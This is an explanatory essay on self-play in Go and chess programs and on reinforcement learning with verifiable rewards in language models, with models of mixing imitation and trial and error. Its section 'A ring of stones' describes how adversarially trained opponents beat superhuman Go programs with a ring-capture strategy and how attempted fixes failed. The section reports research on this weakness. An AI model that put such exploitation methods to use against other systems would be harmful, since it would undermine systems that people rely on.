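To compare self-play with learning from human games, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict moves from an online archive of amateur games. This network predicted 54.3% of the moves in a separate set of professional games, while AlphaGo Zero's network predicted 49.0% after three days of self-play. The network trained on human games also played better at first, but the self-play program was beating it within 24 hours. A network that copies people accurately also copies their mistakes, and a stronger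 player will often choose moves that people would not.

AlphaGo Zero's network predicted the winners of professional games better than the imitator did, although it had never trained on such games. Its published error was 0.177, compared with 0.207 for the imitator, where always giving even odds would produce an error of 0.25. This comparison is less fair than the one on moves because the imitator's training put very little weight on predicting winners.

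AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol after 36 hours of training, whereas that version had trained for several months. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games, it won a match between the two by 100 games to 0. A larger AlphaGo Zero then trained for 40 days and 29 million games. Silver and colleagues rated the programs on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games:

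| Program | Training began with | Elo rating | Notable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Human games | 3,144 | Beat Fan Hui |
| AlphaGo Lee | Human games | 3,739 | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Master | Human games | 4,858 | Beat top professionals 60–0 online |
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | Random play | 5,185 | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |

Without search, the final network was rated only 3,055, so much of the program's strength came from looking ahead during the game.

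The 100–0 score exaggerates the benefit of leaving out human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. In a separate test, the two main design changes each added about 600 Elo points. AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison, since it used the same learning algorithm and type of network but started from human games. It lost to AlphaGo Zero by a wide margin, which suggests that starting from human games did not help in the long run. But Master also kept some hand-designed features and an older method of evaluating positions, so the match does not isolate the effect of human data.

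Master's own record matters more for language models because Master, like them, began by imitating people. It went on to beat the best human players 60–0. Training on reward can therefore take a system well beyond the tradition it started from, even if the system did not learn by self-play from scratch.

### Which traditions survived

AlphaGo Zero's first games were random. After three hours of training it focused on capturing stones, like a human beginner, and after 19 hours its games showed an understanding of territory and of which groups were safe. It learned ladders late, although they are among the first things human players learn. A ladder is a series of forced moves that can run across the whole board. People may learn it so early because a teacher can explain it in a minute.

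During training, the program also played several joseki (corner sequences) that professionals use, including the small avalanche and the knight's move pincer. Silver and colleagues found that its most frequent corner play was a weak move after 10 hours and the 3-3 invasion after 47 hours. In the 3-3 invasion, a player enters a corner at the point on the third line from each edge. This joseki is common among professionals, but the program later favoured a variation that human players had not known.

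AlphaZero, a more general version of the program, extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it began with no knowledge of chess except the rules. After four hours of training, it outperformed Stockfish, a champion chess program that contained decades of human expertise. The training ran on 5,000 specialised processors, so AlphaZero played an enormous number of games in those four hours. In a later match at tournament speed, it won 155 of 1,000 games against Stockfish, lost six and drew the rest (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018, *AlphaZero*). It examined about 60,000 positions a second, a thousandth as many as Stockfish.

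AlphaZero rediscovered much of human chess theory through self-play. The 12 most popular human openings all appeared in its training games. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) reports that the network's implied values for the pieces converged towards the values chess players commonly accept. Because human players and AlphaZero reached many of the same answers independently, there is better evidence for those answers than either source would provide alone.

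Humans and AlphaZero developed their opening play by different routes. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* measured the variety of first moves in bits, where b bits are equivalent to an even choice among 2^b moves. Recorded human games from before 1800 had only 0.33 bits of variety, or 1.3 moves, because nearly everyone advanced the king's pawn two squares. By the end of the twentieth century, top players' games had reached 1.87 bits, or 3.7 moves. AlphaZero started with an even choice among all 20 legal moves and narrowed it to the equivalent of seven or eight. The number stayed that high partly because its developers added noise that kept weak moves in play. The early human sample contains just 135 games, but the human pattern is what one would expect if people mostly copied a good move and only gradually explored others.

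Some of AlphaZero's opening choices depended on chance. In the Ruy Lopez, an old chess opening, Black can reply with a small pawn move or with the Berlin defence, which brings out a knight. Four training runs differed only in their random starting points. Two gave the Berlin defence a probability of about 90%, and the other two strongly favoured the pawn move. There is little difference between these replies in chess theory, so neither preference was a mistake. Human players had long considered the Berlin defence slightly worse, until the grandmaster Vladimir Kramnik took it up at the highest level.

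### What human players learned from the programs

Professional Go players now study with programs descended from AlphaGo. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used a superhuman program to compare the estimated chance of winning after the human's choice with the chance after the program's own. This required generating 58 billion alternative game patterns.

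Professional Go players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played previously unseen moves more often, and Shin and colleagues found that these new moves became associated with higher quality. Scientific American reports that memorising the programs' usual sequences did not fully explain the gain. The evidence comes from a change over time rather than an experiment, so other changes in professional Go may have contributed. And since a program rated the moves, "better" partly means "more like a program's". That is a reasonable standard when programs beat every professional, though it could miss the programs' own mistakes.

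Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, studied style rather than quality by measuring how strongly the fates of different groups and areas on the board depended on one another. They used about 150 professional games from each four-year period since 1980. This entanglement stayed roughly level until 2007, rose from 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled above its old level. Greater skill alone would not explain the rise, because stronger amateurs play less entangled games than weaker ones. The researchers attribute it to learning from programs. AlphaGo cannot have caused the increase before 2016, but weaker search programs were already improving by then.

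Programs may also have made human play more uniform. Cerioli and colleagues cite earlier work in which players exposed to AI converged on fewer patterns, and other work that found more novelty. Both can happen when many players copy new moves from the same few sources. In the MathWorks contests, code similarly improved rapidly while becoming less varied.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to teach people chess concepts that AlphaZero had learned and human players perhaps had not. They extracted concepts from AlphaZero's network and chose positions that illustrated each one. Four top grandmasters studied these positions, and all four became better at solving positions of this kind. The experiment shows that such teaching is possible, but with only four participants it doesn't show how much the teaching would improve their tournament results.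 It suggests that people can learn at least some of what self-play discovers, and that human culture can therefore absorb it.

### What made the games easy to learn

AlphaGo Zero had no human examples, but it had perfect knowledge of the rules, so it could work out exactly what position each move would lead to and score any finished game. The 29 million games in its longest training run took computing time but harmed nobody, whereas Wills could test perhaps six ways of preparing nardoo. DeepMind later used a related method in AlphaProof, its system for formal mathematics, where conditions are similar because software can check a proof.

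What AlphaZero learned in one game did not carry over to another. It used the same algorithm for all three games but trained a separate network for each. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on RL in games, notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

Some games are too hard to learn from random play. In the computer game StarCraft II, players manage an economy and an army in real time and see only part of the map. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the highest league of human players in 2019, first learned to imitate recorded human games. It then improved by playing against other versions of itself. Learning from human games let AlphaStar succeed often enough to learn from reward, as pretraining on human text does for a language model.

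### A ring of stones

Superhuman Go programs turned out to have a weakness that an amateur can exploit. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which also learns by self-play. The researchers trained an opponent solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. This opponent gets KataGo to form a ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo fails to detect the threat in time.

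The attacker won 97.3% of games against a version of KataGo that ran 4,096 simulations per move, enough for superhuman play, according to the researchers' project page, *Adversarial policies in Go*. The attacker plays badly by ordinary standards. One of the researchers learned its strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs without computer help. A companion page, *Vision transformer*, lists five other strong programs with the same weakness, including Leela Zero and FineArt.

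Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to repair it. KataGo's developers were already starting a small share of its training games, 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent, from positions that contained such rings. The retrained program no longer lost to the original attacker. But Tseng and colleagues trained a new attacker that won 56% of its games against KataGo's May 2024 network, even when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations per move.

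They also trained a copy of KataGo over nine rounds, with attacker and defender taking turns to improve. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% as much computation as the defender, won 81% of games against it at 512 simulations per move. A program with a different type of network had the same weakness. Most of the successful attacks still used a ring, but changed its size or the stones inside it in ways that would hardly trouble a human player.

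Since changing the network did not help, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that meets only opponents with its own strength and habits may never explore some kinds of position and settle on a way of judging groups that fails only in those positions. In the spatial version of Rogers' model, copiers deep inside their own territory had a similar problem because they met nobody with different information. Human players, by contrast, face a wide variety of opponents, and a teacher can explain to a novice how to defend a ring.

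As of late 2026, no fix is known to have worked. KataGo's project log lists considerably stronger networks, the latest from April 2026, but no fix for the weakness. Greater average strength is poor evidence of a fix, since KataGo was already superhuman when the attacks began. The newest networks may resist attacks better than the one from May 2024, but finding out would require training attackers against them.

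### A goal that the rules supplied

These games show that trial and error can take a system past the best human skill, with or without human examples, when each practice attempt takes few resources and an exact rule identifies success. They also show that the system can keep the parts of a tradition that help it succeed and discard those that don't.

Self-play systems reveal very little about where values come from, because their developers chose the goal. AlphaGo Zero received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, so winning by half a point was worth as much as winning by a large margin. AlphaZero's developers changed the objective to suit chess, so it maximised its expected result, including draws. When a program gave up a joseki or sacrificed a queen, it had found a different way to pursue the goal its developers had set.

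In Go and chess, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a new move can work even if the opponent neither understands nor accepts it. But success in dealing with other people often depends on what they accept, as it does in Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and alliances. Scoring a program on wins and losses also doesn't reward it for making the game enjoyable for its opponent.

Human players resign hopeless games partly out of courtesy. AlphaGo Zero resigned because DeepMind's engineers wrote a rule to save computing time, with a threshold set to keep mistaken resignations below 5%. It cannot have learned to resign from its reward, since a resigned game counts as a loss.

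## How far does reinforcement learning take a language model beyond human text?

Like AlphaStar, a language model has to imitate people first, or it would succeed too rarely to learn from reward. Researchers disagree about whether RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) then gives the model new abilities or mainly makes it use the ones it already has.

### One update

Many RLVR systems use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes how it works. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and a program gives each answer a reward r. The answer's advantage A compares its reward with the rest of the group:

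A = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

Training makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely and those of answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a model writes eight versions of the booking function and two of them pass the tests. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each passing version has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each failing version has (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. If only one version had passed, its advantage would have been +2.65, so GRPO reinforces a success more strongly when it is rare.

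Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If a passing version contains a needless loop, the loop becomes more likely along with the correct comparison. Over many groups, the effect on the loop should roughly cancel out, since needless loops also appear in versions that fail. GRPO limits how far one update can change a token's probability, and developers can add a penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model.

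If all eight versions fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Learning*, point out that a fixed set of problems therefore becomes less useful as the model improves. They used programs to generate new puzzles that the model could solve only sometimes. On one task, this gave a final score of 71.8, compared with 33.3 for the alternatives.

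The inherited prior therefore determines which problems a model can begin to learn from. With 16 answers per question, the number DeepSeek used, a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has a 1.6% chance of at least one success, while a model that succeeds once in ten has an 81% chance. If learning from human text raises the success rate from one in a thousand to one in ten, the model becomes about 50 times as likely to learn from the problem.

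### Learning to reason from right and wrong answers

DeepSeek tested what RL could do immediately after pretraining. Its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. The researchers skipped supervised fine-tuning because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model explored. They trained the new model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on problems in mathematics, coding and logic. It earned one reward for a correct final answer and another for marking its reasoning and answer as separate sections, but neither reward depended on how it reasoned.

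R1-Zero trained on about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 updates. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. Its answers grew longer, and words such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent early in training and became common only after about 8,000 updates. Nobody showed the model examples of self-correction during RL, although human text contains many examples of people noticing an error and starting again.

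Memorization could explain part of the gain, because the 2024 examination took place before the July 2024 cutoff for DeepSeek-V3's training text. DeepSeek removed passages that shared ten-token sequences with test questions, but it acknowledges that this cannot catch paraphrases. A Chinese olympiad held after the cutoff is a better test. DeepSeek-R1, a later model that also trained on example responses, scored 78.8% on it, compared with 43.2% for DeepSeek-V3.

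### Practice problems by the million

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepMind's AlphaProof, which relied on RL for most of its training in formal proof. AlphaProof's 3-billion-parameter network first learned to predict tokens in a large body of code and mathematics. It then learned to imitate about 300,000 proof steps from a library of human-written proofs in Lean, a formal language whose software checks every step.

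Far fewer problems are written in Lean than in ordinary mathematical language. DeepMind therefore had a language model translate about a million problems into some 80 million Lean statements, often producing many versions of the same problem. A mistranslation did little harm, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the resulting statement. AlphaProof trained on these statements for about 80,000 processor-days, learning from the proofs and disproofs that Lean accepted. Each step had a reward of −1, which favoured short proofs.

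At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof proved three of the five non-geometry problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. Each proof took two or three days of extra RL on variants of that problem. Human experts translated the problems into Lean, and when a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, a Gemini model suggested hundreds of candidate answers for AlphaProof to test.

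DeepSeek-R1-Zero and AlphaProof practised on problems that mostly came from people. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) had a model set its own problems. Each task consists of a program, an input and an output, and the model must work out one of these from the others. For a program that sorts a list, it might predict the output for 3, 1, 2, find an input that gives a certain output, or write the program from example inputs and outputs. Running the program shows whether the answer is right.

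The same model sets the tasks and solves them. Its reward for setting a task is 1 minus its average success rate on that task, or zero if it always or never succeeds. For example, a task it solves in two of eight attempts gives a reward of 0.75. This encourages the model to set tasks that it can only just solve.

Models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points on average. Zhao and colleagues' system also scored 1.8 points higher overall than earlier models that had practised on problems chosen by people. The "zero" in its name refers only to the data for RL, since the models had already been pretrained. What they learned in pretraining affected the results. A 7-billion-parameter model specialised in code began 3.6 points behind the ordinary version in mathematics and finished 0.7 points ahead.

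### Does RL create ability or select it?

Researchers have tried to answer this by giving models many attempts at the same problems. A model's pass@1 is its average chance of solving a problem in one attempt. Its pass@k is the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts.

Suppose a base model (the model before RL) solves each of two problems 5% of the time. RL raises its success rate on one problem to 60% but lowers it to zero on the other. The model's pass@1, its average success rate on a single attempt, rises from 5% to 30%. Its pass@256, the chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts, averaged over both problems, falls from almost 100% to 50%. The trained model is more useful to someone who asks once, but it can no longer solve one of the problems.

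Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base*, found a similar pattern in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. RL-trained models solved more problems than their base models when both had a few attempts at each problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate RL run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the success rate within 256 attempts (pass@256) kept falling.

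Yue and colleagues checked whether a base model's correct answers in mathematics were lucky guesses, since wrong reasoning sometimes leads to the right number. They read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems that the base model could solve. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one answer had sound reasoning. They found the same pattern in coding, where a program is very unlikely to pass every test by chance. The base model also assigned high probability to the RL model's answers, although this check used only two problems.

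Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach, but doesn't teach it fundamentally new ways to reason. Distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's written reasoning, raised pass@k well above the base model's. In terms of cultural evolution, the small model gained new abilities through social learning but not through trial and error.

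The paper *ProRL* reached the opposite conclusion, finding that models trained with RL for longer could produce solutions absent from the base model. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), who report this finding in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, suggest a way to reconcile the two results. In controlled tests with artificial tasks, RL took models beyond their earlier limits if supervised training had first taught them the separate basic skills, but not if it had taught them complete solutions. For example, a model that can sort a list and compare two bookings might learn through reward to sort the bookings by start time and compare only neighbours.

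Part of the disagreement is about how many attempts should count. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that a base model can in principle produce anything, since even random tokens would include a correct solution after an astronomical number of attempts. They treat a solution as within the model's reach if it appears within a realistic number of attempts, such as 128 or 1,024. By a similar standard, RL added to AlphaProof's ability, because the final version solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with 300 search simulations, and earlier versions could not match this even with vastly more search.

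### Borrowing one token in 25

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the places in an answer where RL makes a difference. They compared Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, with a copy they had trained with GRPO. On 120 AIME problems, RL raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%.

The base model and the RL model then wrote answers together. At each position, if both models ranked the same token first, the base model sampled the next token as usual. If their top-ranked tokens differed, which happened at about 4% of positions, the answer used the RL model's top-ranked token. This raised pass@1 to 18.4%, achieving 90.5% of the gain from RL.

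A second run used more attempts, and its figures for one attempt therefore differ slightly:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | RL model | Base model with borrowed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The RL model's lead over the base model disappeared at 256 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted. But the mixed answers solved more problems than the RL model's own. Borrowing the RL model's choices kept most of its accuracy and more of the base model's variety. It is less certain that the mixed answers beat the base model at 256 attempts, and producing them required running both models at once.

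Four per cent is also more than it sounds, since it amounts to roughly 250 borrowed tokens per answer, and every borrowed token affected what the base model wrote next. The mixed answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, nearly twice the length of the base model's own.

Simpler changes recovered much less of the gain. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the RL model did, recovered 35%. Forcing it to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places lowered pass@1 to 4.5%. Zhang and colleagues also sampled in a way that strongly favours answers the base model is already likely to give. This helped on an easier set of problems but brought no consistent gain on AIME, which counts against the idea that RL only makes the base model's likely answers more likely.

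Zhang and colleagues say their results do not show that RL creates lines of reasoning that the base model lacks. Their detailed tests used only the 4-billion-parameter model, but on the easier problems, borrowing also recovered 88.6% of the gain for an 8-billion-parameter model and 86.5% for a 3-billion-parameter model.

Better choices at individual steps can still amount to a new ability when a task is long. Suppose a proof requires 50 correct decisions in a row and a base model gets each one right half the time. It would complete the proof about once in 10^15 attempts. If RL raises its accuracy to 95% per decision, it would succeed about once in 13. The base model could make each decision correctly, but in practice it would never complete the proof. The difference is smaller in real proofs, because a model can notice a mistake and go back, but small improvements still matter more as tasks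 get longer.

### Proofs that nobody had written

These studies of creation and selection used small models by 2026 standards. Microsoft AI (2026) describes RL for MAI-Thinking-1, a model with a trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active at a time. Its performance kept improving log-linearly, meaning that each equal gain required multiplying the amount of training by about the same factor. Microsoft did not train it on the output of other companies' models, so its abilities were not distilled from them. The steady gains suggest that RL continues to help at this scale, but a separate test would be needed to measure what the base model could do in many attempts.

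By late 2026, language models were producing complete proofs that no human text contained, though their training text may have contained the definitions, techniques and partial results behind them. In August, Channel Insider's *OpenAI Says Unreleased Astra Model Advanced 10 Long-Standing Math Problems* (2026) reported that a version of OpenAI's next major model had solved ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each open for a decade or more. In October, OpenAI posted hundreds of further manuscripts by an unreleased model.

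It is harder to tell how much of this success comes from RL. OpenAI used RL to train GPT-5.6, an earlier family of models, rewarding reasoning that led to successful output, according to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models*. But OpenAI did not disclose the number of parameters, the architecture or most details of the training. The models also learned from licensed data, users' data and material from human trainers.

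An earlier OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad raised the same difficulty. The Decoder describes it as a general-purpose reasoning model developed with RL, and reports criticism that OpenAI had not disclosed its architecture, training data or costs. One of its developers told Scientific American that earlier reasoning models were very good at tasks whose answers are easy to check, but that proofs are not trivial to evaluate. If RL taught this model to write proofs in ordinary language, the reward probably depended on more than whether a final number was correct.

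In OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*, a researcher recalls trying a model on a set of mathematics problems while the model was still in training. It solved two at first and, by OpenAI's estimate, at least three more as training continued. The later training therefore seems to have added ability, although staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a problem, and the training may have included more than RL.

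Measuring RL's contribution would require giving the base model and the RL model the same problems and the same number of attempts, which outsiders cannot do with an unreleased model. AlphaProof's results are less impressive than those of 2026, but they provide clearer evidence for RL because Hubert and colleagues published its progress from the end of imitation training to the end of RL.

### How much computing goes into RL

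The RL run for DeepSeek-R1-Zero took 101,000 processor-hours. Training DeepSeek-V3, which supplied the base model, had taken about 2.8 million hours on the same type of processor, so RL added less than 4%. Olmo 3's longer RL run added just over 10%.

Both examples date from 2025, and RL's share of computing may be much higher in the leading models of late 2026. Developers have a reason to increase it because improvement is log-linear, so each further gain requires multiplying the amount of RL. If a developer increased R1-Zero's RL run tenfold and left pretraining unchanged, RL would use more than a quarter of the total computing.

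RL's share of computing is also a poor measure of its influence. RL added less than 4% to the computing used for R1-Zero but raised its AIME score fivefold. Much of the computing in RL goes into generating answers, and the model learns nothing from a group of answers that all fail or all succeed.

### Does the reasoning stay readable?

Imitating human text keeps a model close to the way people write, but rewarding correct answers doesn't, because the reward is the same whether or not anyone can follow the reasoning. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of reasoning, and its output was often hard to read.

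DeepSeek studied this drift in a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model. As RL continued, the model mixed languages more and more. In a second run, the researchers added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the intended language, and the mixing stayed under control. Mathematics scores were about the same with and without this reward, but coding scores were slightly lower with it. Keeping to one language may therefore have made the model a little less capable, though one small experiment is weak evidence.

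RL can also make a model's language more uniform. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the base model used an average of 15.6 different openings across 16 answers to the same problem, while the RL model used 3.2. The RL model used "Wait" 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 for the base model. People can still read these answers easily, and even R1-Zero's reasoning mixed two human languages, so these examples are far from a private language.

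DeepSeek deliberately brought R1's reasoning back towards human habits. People rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more of it the same way, and R1 trained on the results before its own RL began. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often wrote "I". DeepSeek's researchers acknowledge that the raw reasoning may have had potential beyond the limits of human habits. They kept the language reward despite the lower coding scores because people found the output easier to read.

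## What does Rogers' reasoning imply for mixing imitation with reinforcement learning?

Training a language model on human text and then on reward combines copying with trial and error. In Rogers' model, copying brought a population lasting gain only when a check followed. How far this applies to AI depends on how much of the copied text is out of date and how often the grader detects it.

### Rogers' model in terms of training

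| In Rogers' model | In training a language model |
|---|---|
| The environment changes | A fact, rule or software library changes after people have written about it |
| Copying | Pretraining on what they wrote |
| The penalty for investigating, c | Computing time for attempts, work on tasks and tests, and any harm from failures |
| A critical learner's check | The grader |
| Fitness | How well the model performs, less what its training took |

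Only some text becomes outdated in Rogers' sense. If a library's developers rename the function that reads dates, a booking program copied from old forum posts stops working, but the rule for deciding whether two bookings overlap stays the same.

*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* measured the effect of such changes by teaching a small language model where 2,000 fictional people lived. Each generation trained on text that was 30% new and correct, with the rest written by the previous model. When nobody moved, no answers were outdated. When each person had a 40% chance of moving between generations, inheriting the previous model's weights preserved both knowledge and mistakes. Models that inherited weights answered correctly 28% of the time and named a former city for 21% of people, compared with 12% and 8% for models that started from the original pretrained weights.

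Pretraining followed by RLVR resembles a critical social learner, which copies first and investigates only if the copied behaviour fails. A critical learner can then look for a new behaviour from scratch, but a language model learns nothing from a question if all its answers fail.

The analogy also fails for a more basic reason: Rogers' paradox depends on copiers and investigators competing for offspring, and nothing like that happens inside a single language model. The developer decides how much of each kind of learning to use and can choose the mixture that works best. Developers can still compete with each other, as can people and AI systems, since each can save effort by copying what another has found out.

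Copying also takes more resources in AI than in Rogers' model, where copiers give up nothing. Pretraining, the copying stage, took far more computing than RL did for Olmo 3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It takes little computing only when measured per task, because one run supplies behaviour for an enormous number of tasks.

### A check that misses mistakes

The critical snerdwumps could always tell whether a copied behaviour worked. Suppose instead that a learner notices a wrong behaviour only with probability d. If it notices, it investigates and finds the right behaviour, and otherwise it keeps the wrong one. Let A be the share of the population that ends up with the right behaviour. A copy is right with probability (1 − u)A, so

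A = (1 − u)A + d[1 − (1 − u)A],

which gives

A = d / (1 − (1 − u)(1 − d)).

In the long run, the share of the population that corrects a mistake by learning equals the share whose behaviour stops being right when the environment changes, which is uA. Average fitness is therefore 1 + A(b − uc), or 1 + 0.96A with the same invented numbers as before (b = 1, c = 0.4 and u = 0.1).

| Chance of noticing a wrong behaviour | Share who are right | Average fitness |
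|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1.96 |
| 50% | 91% | 1.87 |
| 25% | 77% | 1.74 |
| 14% | 62% | 1.60 |
| 10% | 53% | 1.51 |
| 0% | 0% | 1.00 |

Pure trial and error scores 1.60, so the mixture is better only if the check catches more than about one wrong behaviour in seven. This threshold falls to about 1.5% if the environment changes once in a hundred generations, and rises to 39% if it changes in three generations out of ten.

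These figures are illustrative and are not estimates for any AI system. They also make pure trial and error look better than it is, because they assume that an investigation never fails. In RLVR, the same grader detects the mistake and guides the search for something better, so a model trained from scratch with a poor grader would do badly too. The comparison fits better where a thorough investigation is possible but slow, for example when a program's tests take seconds but its faults appear only after a year of use.

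A check that misses half of all mistakes does surprisingly well in the table, because whoever copies a missed mistake has another chance to notice it. This works only if the misses are random. The booking tests that leave out bookings meeting at ten will miss the same fault every time. If a check always catches half of the kinds of mistake and never the other half, average fitness in the example is 1.48, midway between 1.96 and 1.00. That is worse than pure trial and error, even though the check still catches half of the mistakes on average.

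Skills such as programming can therefore gain a great deal from the mixture where the tests are thorough. The effect on norms is harder to predict. While circumstances stay the same, a useful norm needs no check, because faithful copying preserves it. If circumstances change and the grader can't detect the difference, learners keep copying a norm that no longer helps anyone.

A grader can also reject a norm that still works, as a cook might reject the last steps of preparing manioc because they take time and seem to do nothing. If 5% of those who follow the norm reject it in each generation, and nobody rediscovers it, only 36% still follow it after 20 generations. Trial and error then leaves the population worse off than copying alone would have.

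### People who learn from an AI that learns from people

Collins and colleagues restored competition between copying and investigating to the model. They simulated 1,000 people in a world that has a 1% chance of changing at each step. People whose behaviour suits the world have a 93% chance of surviving each step, and the others have an 85% chance. Newcomers replace those who die and usually inherit a survivor's way of learning.

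A person can copy someone else, copy an AI system, or learn alone, which works about 63% of the time. After each step, the AI adjusts to match the population's average, so it is right about as often as people are. Copying a person or the AI carries no penalty.

Over 200,000 steps, the population's level of adaptation, on a scale from 0 to 1, settled at 0.58. It was the same whether people could only learn alone, could also copy one another, or could also copy the AI. Making it harder or less reliable to copy people, which gave the AI an advantage, changed nothing. Collins and colleagues then tried several strategies and some possible side effects:

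| Change to the simulation | Effect on the population's long-run level |
|---|---|
| People cannot use the AI when learning alone is likelier to work | None, although they rely on the AI much less |
| People learn alone if the AI's answer turns out to be wrong | Higher |
| The AI updates too rarely | Lower, especially in a fast-changing world |
| The AI investigates the world itself, cheaply and reliably | Higher |
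| The AI investigates often but badly | Lower, unless people check its answers |
| Using the AI weakens people's ability to learn alone | Lower than with checking alone |

The first two rows differ in when people decide. Choosing in advance between the AI and learning alone can help an individual, but it adds no new information when the AI is wrong. Trying the AI's answer first and then investigating if it fails adds information that the AI and other people can copy at the next step. The benefit was smaller when the world changed very fast.

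In the simulation of lost ability, each use of the AI multiplied a person's chance of learning alone by 0.9, so seven uses more than halved it. When people could also learn from one another, at a larger penalty, they gradually turned away from the AI and the population's level stayed high. The 0.9 figure is an assumption of the model and was not measured in chatbot users.

Choosing in advance may work better with more options and better information. Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?*, extended the simulation to three AI systems. One learned from people who had copied at the previous step, another from people who had investigated, and the third from everyone. When people chose at random how to learn, the level settled at 0.578. When a program tracked how well every person and AI was doing and chose a source for each learner, the level reached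 0.926. People can rarely follow the performance of a thousand possible teachers, as the program did.

Bhatt and colleagues also tested people on multiple-choice mathematics questions. Participants in a pilot study answered about 60% correctly without help. Others, who could hand questions to an AI or another person, got 58% right, and suggestions about whom to ask raised this only to 61%. Accuracy reached 65.2% when participants who had answered a question wrongly had to hand over the next one of that type. These gains are far smaller than the simulated one, so better advice about whom to copy may help less in practice than the model predicts.

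In a related model, *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* asks how reliable an AI system will be if it trains on what its users write. People either find out a fact for themselves, at a cost c, or ask the AI, which is right with probability a. A right answer is worth 1, so finding out is worth 1 − c and asking is worth a. People switch to whichever is worth more until the two are equal, at which point

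a = 1 − c.

If finding out uses up 30% of the benefit of being right, the AI ends up right 70% of the time, whatever its design. A more accurate AI would attract more users, so fewer people would investigate and the next version's training text would contain more outdated copies. If 5% of facts change each generation and copying is perfect, about 12% of the training text must come from people who found out for themselves to keep the AI at 70%. If the AI always gives the majority answer in its training text, that share rises to about 32%, because a new fact has to appear more often than the old one before the AI will state it.

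Nobody gains from the AI in this version, as in Rogers' original model, but some people do gain when learning costs differ between them. With costs spread evenly between 0 and 0.6, the average payoff was 0.84 with the AI and 0.70 without it, and the gains went to people who found learning hardest. If users can check an answer at a cost of 0.05 and investigate when it is wrong, the average payoff rises to about 0.93 even when everyone has the same learning cost, c. This advantage disappears if a check costs c(1 − c) or more, which is 0.21 here. These results come from equations and simulations, and no experiment with real users has tested them.

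### Agents that follow an expert, then stop

All these simulations fix in advance how well copying and investigating work. In RL experiments, the agents had to learn how to do both.

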